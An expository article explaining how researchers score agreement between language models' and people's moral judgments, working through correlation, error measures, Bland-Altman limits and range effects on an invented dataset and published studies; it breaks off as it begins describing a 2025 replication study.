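# Measuring agreement between language models and people on moral judgments

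## What is compared when a model's moral judgments are scored

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever a user writes. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People ask these assistants moral questions, and psychologists and computer scientists have tried to measure how closely the replies agree with human judgment. Researchers nearly always give a group of people and a model the same moral cases, collect both sets of answers, and compute a number for how well they match.

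Researchers measure agreement for different reasons. Because people use models as advisers, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, asked whether the advice reflects the range of views that people hold. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, asked whether a model could stand in for the volunteers in psychology experiments. Agreement scores measure how closely a model's judgments resemble those of a particular group of people, not whether that group judged rightly.

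### What people supply

An item is one moral case, vignette or dilemma that people and the model both judge. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) assembled 687 items with an obvious answer and 680 without one. In one of the obvious items, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit him. In one of the others, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

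People answer either on a scale or with a verdict. Dillion and colleagues used a scale from −4 (very immoral) to +4 (very moral) for 464 scenarios from five earlier publications, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from a car. A scale records severity, while a yes/no question would not distinguish lying from murder, since most people would call both immoral. *Not All Authors Are Equal*, a set of experiments on plagiarism, used a nine-point scale from "Not at all immoral" to "Extremely immoral", widened from seven points so that participants could express finer differences. This scale has no positive half, so a kind act and a neutral one get the same rating.

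Russo and colleagues took their verdicts from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and strangers judge who was in the wrong. Their data set holds 51,776 judgments on 1,618 dilemmas, an average of 32 each. The forum has five standard rulings, including "everyone is at fault" and "no one is". Russo and colleagues kept only the two that plainly blame or clear the person asking, and recoded them as "unacceptable" and "acceptable".

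Researchers summarise the human answers to each item in a few standard ways. The item mean is the average rating. For yes/no answers, coded 1 for "acceptable" and 0 for "unacceptable", it is the share of people who call the act acceptable. The majority verdict is the answer that more than half of the raters gave. Consensus is the share of raters who gave the majority verdict, and it runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity. An item is easy if nearly all raters agree on it and contested if they split.

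### Turning a model's output into a number

The simplest method is to ask the model each question once and record its reply, but this gives coarse numbers. Matthew Grizzard and his team collected ratings of 60 situations from 940 people and compared the averages with ratings from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the human averages took 57 different values, while one model used nine and the other 16. Part of that gap probably arises because an average over many people can fall between two points on the rating scale, while a single reply usually falls on one.

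Asking a model the same question many times gives a finer measure than asking once. A model picks its words partly at random, so its replies can differ, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. Russo and colleagues asked the model about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgments of it, then took the share of "acceptable" replies. A share of 32 human answers reflects any disagreement among 32 people, whereas a share of 32 replies from one model reflects how consistently that model answers. Dillion and colleagues likewise write that any given model can act as only a single participant.

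A researcher with access to the model's internals can read its answer probabilities directly instead of sampling replies. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The researcher can ask for a one-word verdict and look up the probability that the reply begins with "acceptable". However, several tokens may begin the same answer, so their probabilities must be added up. Some providers reveal only the few most likely tokens, and a model about to write "My answer is" puts its probability on "My". *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a fixed-choice answer from ten models in the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. It tested whether the answers stayed the same when the options were listed in full or by letter, and in the original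 order or reversed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, the largest models reached 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the software let them write only one of the permitted options. Having models write a percentage for every option came closest to the spread of answers in human groups. The surveys were political, but the problems with first-token probabilities don't depend on the topic.

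Whichever method a researcher uses, the way a question is presented affects the model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, used dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes that must kill one group or another, and varied only the presentation. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53% of the verdicts of LLaMa2-7B-chat and 20% of those of the much larger LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct. Swapping which group came first changed 78% of the verdicts of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had mostly been choosing the same label regardless of what it stood for. LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct gave the same verdict across all 16 versions of the prompt on 12.6% of the dilemmas, and no other model did so on more than 1.3%. When one option killed people and the other spared them, LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct chose to spare them 99% of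 the time under the "Case" labels, so a failure to follow the instructions does not explain its changes of verdict.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. The models usually gave the same verdict when a prompt was repeated. GPT-4.1 did so all three times on 96.1% of the dilemmas, and DeepSeek V3, the least consistent, on 86.6%. But asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts across the four models, and moving identical instructions into the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) changed 22.5%. Dropping the fixed labels and letting the models reply freely changed 55%. This last figure is less certain because another model had to sort the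 free replies into five categories, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66% of the time.

Scherrer and colleagues had already proposed a remedy, which is to average over the forms. They define the action likelihood as the total probability of all the replies that amount to choosing a given action. Nobody can list all such replies, so they estimate it: draw a number of replies, sort each into an action by fixed rules, and take the share. The marginal action likelihood then averages these shares over different wordings and answer orders of the same question:

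p(a | x) = Σ w(z) · p(a | z(x))

Here x is the item, a is the action, z(x) is the item in one particular form, and the weights w(z) add up to 1. Scherrer and colleagues used six forms, combining three wordings with two answer orders, and collected ten replies per form for the ambiguous items and five for the clear ones. They weighted the forms equally, but acknowledge that the data don't determine the weights and that other weights can lead to other conclusions.

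Suppose a model calls an act acceptable with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three wordings when "acceptable" is listed first, and with probability 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 when it is listed second. The average of the six, 0.6, is the model's marginal action likelihood. A model that gave 0.6 under every form would have the same marginal action likelihood, even though the order of the options does not affect its answers. A study that tested the first model only with "acceptable" listed first would report 0.8.

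Marginal action likelihoods in the middle of the range are the hardest to interpret. A value of 0.5 may come from a model that is evenly divided under every question form. It may also come from a model that is sure of its answer under each form but gives opposite answers under different forms, as several small OpenAI models of that period, such as text-ada-001, roughly did even on the clear items. Or the model may have given no valid answer, because Scherrer and colleagues entered 0.5 for any form that yielded none. They therefore also report a consistency measure, which drops when the forms disagree.

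*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) applied this method to 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-Mini, with 60 replies per item. Scherrer and colleagues had found that most of their 28 models were undecided on ambiguous items. Sauter and Schirmer used items from the same ambiguous set and found that 19 of the 22 models leaned towards the action that keeps the moral rule, and that newer releases from most companies leaned more strongly towards it than older ones.

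### An invented data set

Eight made-up items illustrate how each score works. Ten imaginary people and three imaginary models judge every item. Each model's number for an item is the probability that it answers "acceptable", averaged over wordings and answer orders.

| Item | Case | Human share "acceptable" | Majority verdict | Consensus | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
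| 1 | A man kicks a dog for amusement | 0 | unacceptable | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | A nurse steals a patient's wedding ring | 0 | unacceptable | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | A student reads a roommate's diary out of curiosity | 0.1 | unacceptable | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| 4 | A son tells his dying father a comforting lie | 0.4 | unacceptable | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| 5 | A woman reports her brother's tax fraud | 0.6 | acceptable | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.54 |
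| 6 | A driver breaks the speed limit to get an injured child to hospital | 0.9 | acceptable | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 7 | A boy returns a lost wallet | 1 | acceptable | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 8 | A neighbour shares food with a hungry family | 1 | acceptable | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

Model A always gives the majority's answer with complete certainty. Model B matches the human share exactly on six items and has the two contested ones the wrong way round. Model C gives 0.3 plus 0.4 times the human share, so it ranks the items in the same order as people do but never goes below 0.30 or above 0.70, even where all ten people agree. Which of the three agrees best with people depends on the score used.

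### Four levels at which answers can match

Researchers can compare the two sides at the level of the average, the majority verdict, the whole spread of answers, or the single person.

To compare averages, researchers usually compute the item-level correlation, which measures how closely the mean human answer and the model's number rise and fall together across items. Averaging answers on a rating scale loses a lot of information. Ten people who all answer 0 have the same mean as five who answer −4 and five who answer +4, but only the second group disagrees. Averaging yes/no answers loses less, since a share of 0.4 among ten people can only mean that four said yes and six said no.

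Majority accuracy is the share of items on which the model's verdict matches the majority verdict. It simplifies both the human and the model responses further, to one verdict per item. Items 1, 3 and 4 all become "unacceptable", although ten people condemned the act in item 1 and six did in item 4. Model C's 0.46 and 0.54 on the contested items become the same two verdicts as Model A's 0 and 1. A tie has no majority verdict, so the researcher must drop the item or invent a rule for it. Sauter and Schirmer keep slightly more detail. They pooled the answers of 132 people into one artificial respondent and sorted its preferences, like the models', into three classes, counting everything from 0.4 to 0.6 as ambiguous. By that rule, both contested items in the table would be ambiguous.

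Comparing whole distributions preserves the split in people's judgments. Russo and colleagues object that earlier work on the Reddit forum typically reduced each dilemma to one label, from the majority or the most upvoted comment, and they keep every judgment. A distributional distance then measures how far the model's spread of answers to an item is from the human spread. The distributions don't record which answers came from the same person.

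That link matters for per-participant prediction, in which the model predicts one person's answer to an item, usually from a description of the person or from their other answers. This requires the full record, which for the invented data means 80 separate answers instead of the eight shares in the table. Four of the ten people accept the comforting lie in item 4, and six accept the report to the tax office in item 5. The four who accept the lie could all be among the six who accept the report, or they could be exactly the four who reject it. The table is the same either way, but someone who knows that a person accepted the lie should predict "acceptable" for the report in the first case and "unacceptable" in the second.

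## Correlating average ratings item by item

To compute an item-level correlation, a researcher writes down two numbers for each item, the human item mean and the model's rating. The usual formula is Pearson's correlation coefficient, written r:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

Here h is the item mean, m is the model's rating of the same item, h̄ and m̄ are their averages over all items, and Σ is the sum over items. An item raises the numerator when people and the model both rate it above their own averages, or both below, and lowers it when one rates it above and the other below. The denominator measures how widely the two sets of ratings spread, and keeps r between −1 and 1. On a plot of the model's ratings against the item means, r is 1 when all the points lie on a rising straight line.

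In the invented data, the human shares and each model's numbers average 0.5. On item 3, the roommate's diary, people are 0.4 below their average and Model A is 0.5 below its own, so the product adds 0.20 to the numerator. The eight products sum to 1.50. The squared deviations sum to 1.34 for people and 2.00 for Model A, so r = 1.50 / √(1.34 × 2.00) = 0.92. The same steps give 0.97 for Model B and 1.00 for Model C.

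Model B gets both contested items the wrong way round, but this barely lowers r. Those items lie close to the average, so each subtracts only 0.01 from the 1.32 that the other six contribute. Items further from the average affect r more, which is also why a set full of easy items can inflate the score.

Model C's perfect score is more surprising, because its rating differs from the human rating on every item. Model C's rating is always 0.3 + 0.4h, so its average is 0.3 + 0.4h̄, and subtracting the average from each rating leaves a deviation of 0.4(h − h̄). The factor 0.4 appears in both the numerator and the denominator of r, so it cancels. The same happens with any constant and any positive multiplier. On the −4 to +4 scale that Dillion and colleagues used, a model that rated every act two points higher than people do would rate a mildly immoral act as mildly moral, and r would still be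 1.00.

Spearman's correlation, written ρ, goes a step further and discards the distances between ratings. The researcher ranks the items from lowest to highest, once by the human means and once by the model's ratings, gives tied items the average of the ranks they share, and puts the ranks into Pearson's formula. When there are no ties, a shortcut gives the same result:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

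where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Spearman's ρ is 0.88 for Model A, 0.98 for Model B and 1.00 for Model C. Model A loses the most because it gives four items the value 0 and four the value 1, and so puts nothing in order within each group.

Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ can differ on real data. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) compared model and human ratings of words, including how strongly each word relates to taste or smell. For taste and smell, r was considerably higher than ρ, because r gives extra weight to the words with high ratings, while ρ gives as much weight to the order among the low ones. A set of moral cases with a few atrocities and many minor lapses could produce the same gap.

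### The study that reported 0.95

The item-level correlation became prominent in this field through a four-page article by Dillion and colleagues, who tested text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation. They set aside 16 scenarios as examples before collecting the model's ratings of the other 464. The forum post *how are those ai participants doing anyway* describes the prompt as an instruction, four examples drawn at random from the 16, and the new scenario. The model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.95. Older language models had reached 0.79 when they only had to predict whether people would call an act immoral, and text-davinci-003 also did better than Delphi, a model built specifically for moral judgment.

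Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) reported that the responses "correlated 95%" with human ones. Model C has a correlation of 1.00 and no matching answers, so this figure does not mean that 95% of the answers were the same. The square of r is easier to interpret. When r is 0.95, a straight line through the points accounts for about 90% of the variance in the human averages (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The remaining 10% can still leave sizable errors. If the human averages had a standard deviation of 2 points on the nine-point scale, the model's errors would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points even after the best straight-line correction.

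Two of the supporting checks are weaker evidence than they may seem. Within one of the five source data sets, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for both genders and all age groups. But if men and women rank the scenarios in nearly the same order, a single set of ratings will correlate highly with both groups' averages, even if the model has picked up nothing about how they differ. The other check tested for memorisation, since the scenarios came from published papers. According to the forum post, Dillion and colleagues gave the model the opening of a scenario and found that its continuation differed from the real one. This would detect a model that could recite a scenario, but not one that had learned from discussions of the scenarios, or from their published ratings, without being able to recite them.

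Dillion and colleagues called their result "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral judgment may be unusually easy to predict, because it depends heavily on features that a model can detect in the text, such as an intentional agent, damage and a vulnerable victim. They expected models to diverge from people where intuitions compete, and found examples among their own scenarios. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not. The model also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. They also warned that language models tend to collapse the range of human opinion into one typical answer, and approximate averages better than variation. An item-level correlation uses only averages, so it doesn't test how well models capture that variation.

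In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, four philosophers (Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2023) objected to replacing participants on the strength of such correlations. They asked what a researcher should conclude if a model gave a surprising rating to a new vignette that no person had rated. People might judge that way, the model might have latched onto some feature of the wording, or the vignette might be unlike anything in its training data. Only more human ratings could settle it. This seems right, as the coaches example shows. A correlation over hundreds of scenarios describes the overall fit, so a researcher who knows that r is 0.95 still cannot tell which new scenario will be the next exception. Harding and colleagues do accept that if GPT-4 classifies controlled forest burns as morally good, that is a little evidence that some people would too.

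Pearson's r has remained a main score. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) used it to rank 20 models released between 2020 and 2025 against the World Values Survey, in which people in 55 countries rate how justifiable they find 19 kinds of behaviour. Each of the 1,045 items was therefore a topic in one country, not a vignette. Claude 3 Opus came first with 0.903, GPT-4o reached 0.890, and o1-mini came last with 0.666.

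The value of r also depended on how the researchers scored a model's judgments. Mohammadi and colleagues took one score from the probabilities a model assigned to moral and non-moral wordings of a sentence, and another from a rating the model wrote after brief reasoning. On a second survey, by the Pew Research Center, r for Llama-3.3-70B was 0.591 with the first method and 0.879 with the second. The researchers also linearly rescaled each model's probability scores so that the lowest became −1 and the highest +1. This leaves r unchanged but erases how severe or lenient the model was overall, and an error measure computed on the rescaled scores would partly reflect the rescaling.

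### The same model, measured by its distance from people

Text-davinci-003 looked much less human when researchers measured how far its ratings were from the human averages. Matthew Grizzard, whose earlier research had supplied some of the 464 scenarios, tested it again alongside GPT-4o in the study of 60 situations and 940 raters, published in *Scientific Reports*. According to Ohio State University, the study found that ChatGPT's ratings correlated highly with the human ones but differed clearly from them on 52 of the 60 situations. ChatGPT tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

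Correlation can miss a pattern like this completely. On the scale from −4 to +4, suppose a model's rating is always 0.3 + 1.2h, where h is the human rating. The model rates a bad act at −3.3 instead of −3, a neutral act at 0.3 instead of 0, and a good act at 2.7 instead of 2. Its r is still 1.00. Unlike Model C, which squeezes the human scale, this model stretches it. A real model's errors would not follow a line so exactly, but the closer they come to one, the less they lower r.

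The university's summary calls the 52 gaps meaningful but doesn't give their size in scale points. Size matters because averages over many raters are precise, so even a small gap can be statistically clear. The direction of the gaps is harder to dismiss, because random error would push ratings up about as often as down for any kind of act, while these gaps went in opposite directions for bad and good acts.

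Correlation also drops very little when models clump their ratings on a few values, as these did. One model used only nine values for Grizzard's 60 situations, so each value covers nearly seven situations on average. Model A uses two values where the ten people produce six, and its correlation is still 0.92.

Some clumping comes from how researchers prompt the models. *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, which compared model and human ratings of words, notes that the models answered in whole numbers and were not prompted to use decimals. Rounding also limits how accurate a model can be. If the human averages are spread evenly between whole numbers, a model that always picked the nearest whole number would still be off by a quarter of a point on average.

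Rounding to whole points can only merge situations whose ratings lie within a point of each other, which is a small difference on this scale. Rounding alone therefore can't explain why ChatGPT, according to Ohio State's summary, gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different.

### Measures that catch what correlation misses

The simplest measure of distance is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the model's rating and the item mean, ignoring the sign:

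MAE = Σ|m − h| / n

The typical gap between model and human ratings is 0.125 for Model A, 0.05 for Model B and 0.225 for Model C. The measure is in the units of the scale, so Model C is off by about 22 percentage points on a typical item. Sauter and Schirmer use this measure to compare the models' marginal action likelihoods with the shares of people who chose each action.

A mean absolute error needs a baseline for comparison. A model that ignored the cases and answered 0.5 every time would have an error of 0.375 on the eight invented items, so Model C's 0.225 does reflect some information about people's judgments. On the two contested items alone, that baseline would have an error of only 0.1, while Model A, which gets both majority verdicts right, would have an error of 0.4. Mean absolute error therefore rewards answers near the middle of the scale when the human average is also there,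 even if those answers don't indicate which way people lean.

Dropping the absolute value gives the mean difference, or bias, which shows whether a model is more severe or more lenient than people. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) computed it separately for different kinds of wrongdoing, using vignettes that were also one of Dillion and colleagues' five sources. The vignettes follow moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Models from several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, ranked the vignettes by foundation roughly as people did. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was widest for loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave particularly low ratings.

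A single bias for the whole set would have hidden much of this, because some differences are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. In all three invented models they cancel completely, giving a bias of exactly zero. Model C, for example, is too lenient on the four items that most people condemn and too severe, by equal amounts, on the four that most people accept.

Correlation can stay high even when a model's rating differs from the human average on every vignette. Suppose the human averages have a standard deviation of one point, and a model rates half the vignettes 0.3 points too high and the other half 0.3 points too low, regardless of how serious the vignettes are. The correlation would still be about 0.96.

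Doctors faced the same problem decades earlier when checking whether a new instrument could replace an old one. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) complained that many studies used the correlation coefficient as an indicator of agreement, and wrote that "It is no such thing." They pointed out that it would be amazing if two methods designed to measure the same quantity were unrelated. In one example, two methods of estimating gestational age had a correlation of 0.85, yet babies that one method put at 35 weeks came out anywhere between 34 and 39.5 weeks by the other.

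Their alternative starts with the difference between the two measurements for each subject. The researcher computes the average difference d̄ and the standard deviation s of the differences, and reports a range:

limits of agreement = d̄ ± 2s

If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall inside the limits. Bland and Altman measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, once with a large meter and once with a small one. The correlation was 0.94 and the average difference was only 2.1 litres per minute. But the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8, so the limits ran from about −80 to +76 litres per minute, which they considered unacceptable for clinical purposes. They advised deciding how much disagreement is tolerable for the intended purpose before collecting data.

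For the invented models, the limits are ±0.44 for Model A, ±0.21 for Model B and ±0.53 for Model C. Model C has both the widest limits and the highest correlation. Eight items are far too few for a real estimate, but the arithmetic is the same with 464 items.

Bland and Altman also recommended plotting each difference against the average of the two measurements, since the limits alone don't show where the errors occur. For Model C, the points would fall in a straight line from +0.30 on acts everyone condemns to −0.30 on acts everyone accepts. Model A's differences would be zero at both ends and large in the middle, where people disagree.

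Researchers have begun to apply this method to language models outside ethics. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* reports that ChatGPT scored abstracts 0.24 points higher than human reviewers on average, with about 95% of the differences between −0.99 and 1.47, and describes this as reasonable overall concordance. Whether it would be reasonable for moral ratings depends on the scale and on what the ratings are for. Bland and Altman wanted researchers to answer that question first.

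Some researchers want one number that runs on the same scale as r but falls when the levels are wrong. The statistician Lawrence Lin proposed one in 1989, the concordance correlation coefficient:

ρc = 2s_hm / [s_h² + s_m² + (h̄ − m̄)²]

Here s_hm is the covariance of the human and model ratings (the average product of their deviations from their own means), and s_h² and s_m² are their variances. The coefficient is 1 only when the model's rating equals the human mean on every item. A shift between the two sets of ratings increases the last term in the denominator, and a stretched or squeezed scale makes the two variances unequal. Both lower the coefficient.

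Model C has the same average as the human ratings, so only squeezing lowers its ρc. With the human variance set to 1, the covariance is 0.4 and the model's variance is 0.4² = 0.16, so ρc = 0.8 / 1.16 = 0.69. Models A and B have values of 0.90 and 0.97, close to their Pearson correlations, because neither squeezes the scale and Model A stretches it only slightly.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
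|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.225 |
| Limits of agreement | ±0.44 | ±0.21 | ±0.53 |
| Lin's coefficient | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Both correlations rank Model C first and Model A last, while the other three measures rank Model B first and Model C last. Lin's coefficient shares one weakness with r, since it also rises when the items range widely from condemned to praised. It also combines every kind of error into one figure, so a researcher who sees 0.69 still has to check the means and spreads to find out which errors lowered it.

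### When the order of the cases is enough

A defender of r can reply that many uses of a model's ratings need only the order of the cases. A psychologist with 200 draft vignettes may want the 20 that people will find worst, and will then collect human ratings of those 20 anyway. It doesn't matter if the model is half a point too severe throughout. This is close to a use Dillion and colleagues suggested, trying out test items before showing them to people. Harding and colleagues answer that a pilot study also has to find out where participants misunderstand a question, and that language models are so good at processing text that they won't misunderstand it in the same places.

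Outside ethics, *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) compared human ratings with those of models including Claude 2.1 and Llama, and concluded that people and models tend to rank items similarly even when their ratings differ. Spearman's ρ was between 0.50 and 0.62, while Cohen's kappa, which counts exact matches and corrects for those expected by chance, was between 0.34 and 0.44. The gap between the coefficients is limited evidence for this conclusion, though, because they aren't on a common scale. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of studies on automated grading, cautions that correlations have no benchmarks directly comparable to those for agreement.

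The defender also argues that a researcher can correct errors that follow a straight line. Someone who collected human ratings for a few of the invented items would find that Model C's ratings are 0.3 + 0.4h, and could recover the human share exactly by subtracting 0.3 from each rating and dividing by 0.4. Bland and Altman likewise allow for subtracting a consistent bias from a new instrument. On this view, Model C is the best of the three models and merely uses the scale oddly. That is a fair description if the researcher has human ratings to correct it with.

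This sort of correction cannot fix Model A, because it gives the same value to kicking a dog and to lying to a dying father. People gave different shares to the two items in 26 of the 28 possible pairs. Model C orders all 26 pairs as people do and Model B orders 25, but Model A leaves 10 of them tied. Anyone who relies on the ordering argument should therefore report Spearman's ρ or a count of correctly ordered pairs, and check for clumped ratings, since a Pearson correlation of 0.92 does not show that more than a third of the pairs are tied.

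A correction for one kind of case does not carry over to another if the model's errors differ between them. Bias towards severity on care and leniency on loyalty is an error of this kind, and it can reverse the order of the ratings. Suppose people rate a betrayal of one's team at 3.0 for wrongness and an unkind remark at 2.8. A model that is 0.3 points too lenient on loyalty and 0.3 too severe on care would rate them 2.7 and 3.1. It could rank the cases within each category correctly and still get the order wrong when comparing a loyalty case with a care case.

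## How the choice of cases raises or lowers a correlation

A model's item-level correlation depends partly on which cases the researcher picked. The same model can reach 0.95 on one set of moral cases and 0.71 on another while making errors of the same size on both. Nobody has a complete list of moral cases to sample from at random, so researchers assemble the sets themselves. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and write that the evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgments on "carefully curated" scenarios.

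A narrow set of cases, such as 40 vignettes about petty rudeness at work, lowers r, an effect statisticians call range restriction. A set of atrocities and rescues with nothing in between raises r, which they call range enhancement.

### Why a narrow set lowers r

Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, explain range restriction with a study of 150 diabetic adults, in which doctors found a correlation of 0.85 between waist size and body mass index (weight relative to height). When the doctors divided the patients into bands by body mass index, the correlation was strong in the low and high bands but weak or missing between 25 and 35, and they concluded that measuring the waist was particularly important in that middle group. Bland and Altman answered that cutting the range into bands lowers the correlation between any two quantities. In a sample of their own,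 the correlation was 0.82 overall and lower in every band.

If all the patients had nearly the same body mass index, it could explain little of the difference between their waists, and r would be close to zero. Similarly, if people rate every vignette in a set at about −2, there is almost no variation in the human ratings for the model to match. The model's errors are as large as before, but they now make up most of the variation in its ratings, so the correlation is low.

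A short derivation gives the size of the effect. Suppose the model's rating m of an item is a straight-line function of the human mean h plus an error e:

m = a + bh + e

Let σ be the standard deviation of the human means and s the standard deviation of the errors. The variance of the model's ratings is then b²σ² + s², and r² is the part of it that comes from the human means:

r² = b²σ² / (b²σ² + s²)

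Now the researcher switches to a set of items whose human means are spread u times as widely, where u is the new standard deviation divided by the old one. The term b²σ² becomes u²b²σ², while s² stays the same. As shares of the original variance, b²σ² is r² and s² is 1 − r², so the new correlation is

r' = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, give the same formula, arranged slightly differently. They work on employment tests, where an employer wants to know how well a test predicts performance among all applicants but sees only the performance of those hired.

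Suppose a model has r = 0.95 on a varied set of cases, and the next set is a third as widely spread, so u = 1/3. The top of the formula is 0.95 / 3 = 0.317. The bottom is the square root of (1 − r²) + u²r², which is √(0.0975 + 0.1003) = 0.445. The new correlation is 0.317 / 0.445 = 0.71. A psychologist who picks a model for its 0.95 and then uses it to rank a batch of mild lapses should expect a correlation closer to 0.71, even if the model works as well as before.

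| r on the original set | Spread cut to a third | Spread cut to half | Spread doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The formula holds only if the relation between human and model ratings is a straight line over the whole range and the model's errors are equally large throughout. If a model is accurate about murder and unreliable about white lies, testing it only on white lies will lower r by more than the formula gives.

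The formula is exact if the researcher narrowed the range by selecting items according to their human means. Usually she doesn't have those means yet, and picks cases that look serious or clear to her. Hunter and colleagues call this indirect restriction and consider it the most common kind. They estimate that earlier reviews underestimated the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25% because they applied the formula for direct selection to indirectly selected samples. The formula is therefore a rough guide for moral cases.

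### Leaving out the middle

Psychologists have often studied only the people at the two ends of a scale. In 1900, for example, Alfred Binet tested only the five children he considered most intelligent and the six he considered least intelligent in a class of 32. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) reviewed this practice and concluded that it almost always inflates the correlation. In its simulations, the increase was largest when the true correlation was modest and small when it was near 0 or 1. The table above shows the same pattern. Doubling the spread adds 0.26 to a correlation of 0.50 but only 0.04 to one of 0.95.

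A model might have a correlation of 0.80 with people on a set of moral cases whose mean human ratings are spread evenly from −4 to +4. The standard deviation of those means is 2.3. If the researcher drops the cases between −2 and +2, the standard deviation rises to 3.1 and the correlation to 0.87. If she instead keeps only the cases between −1 and +1, the correlation falls to 0.32. The model and its errors are the same for all three sets.

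With a fixed number of participants, using extreme cases makes it easier to detect that two quantities are related at all. A researcher who only wants to know whether a model's ratings follow human ones could save money by testing it on a few very bad and very good acts. But Preacher and colleagues warn against treating the resulting r as a measure of how strong the relation is, or comparing it with r from other studies. They also point out that discarding the middle items makes it impossible to detect a bend in the relation there, or a stretch where it disappears. In moral judgment, people weigh competing considerations in the middle cases, so if these are left out, a model could fail on them without lowering its score.

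The range formula works in this direction too, with u greater than 1, and can undo some of the inflation. Preacher and colleagues had not seen any recent study of extreme groups apply it. The formula tends to understate the inflation when a researcher chooses cases that look clear-cut. If a case looks clearly wrong to her, the raters and the model will probably rate it clearly wrong too, so her selection directly affects both sets of ratings. The statistics chapter *Indirect Selection* simulates this kind of selection. Two quantities have a true correlation of 0.50, and each correlates 0.80 with a third. Keeping only the cases at the two ends of the third quantity raises the correlation between the other two to 0.74 and multiplies the spread of each by 1.38. For that change in spread, the range formula gives a correlation of only 0.62.

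### How easy items inflate the score

A researcher can also raise r by adding items on which everyone agrees. In the invented data, Model B gets both contested items the wrong way round, yet its correlation on all eight items is 0.97. Without the four unanimous items, r is 0.88. If the researcher adds eight more unanimous acts to the original eight, four that everyone condemns and four that everyone accepts, and Model B matches people on all of them, r rises to 0.99.

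| Items | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four that are not unanimous | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| All eight | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| The eight plus eight more unanimous ones | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Each unanimous item adds 0.25 to the numerator of Pearson's formula, while each of Model B's mistakes subtracts 0.01, so one unanimous item offsets twenty-five mistakes. With enough unanimous items, the correlation gets as close to 1 as the researcher likes, even though Model B still gets both contested questions wrong.

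Model B also breaks the assumption of equal errors, because all its errors are on the contested items. The range formula uses the full-set correlation of 0.97 to estimate a correlation of 0.94 for the four items that are not unanimous, but the true value is 0.88. Measures of distance also depend on which items are included. Model B's mean absolute error is 0.10 on the four items, 0.05 on the eight and 0.025 on the sixteen.

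### Thirty cases with no middle

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested Dillion and colleagues' result in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They rewrote 30 of the 464 scenarios in a uniform style, then made a second version of each by changing a few words, sometimes a single letter, to alter its meaning. In one original, a person cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him, and the second version changes "shame" to "shave".

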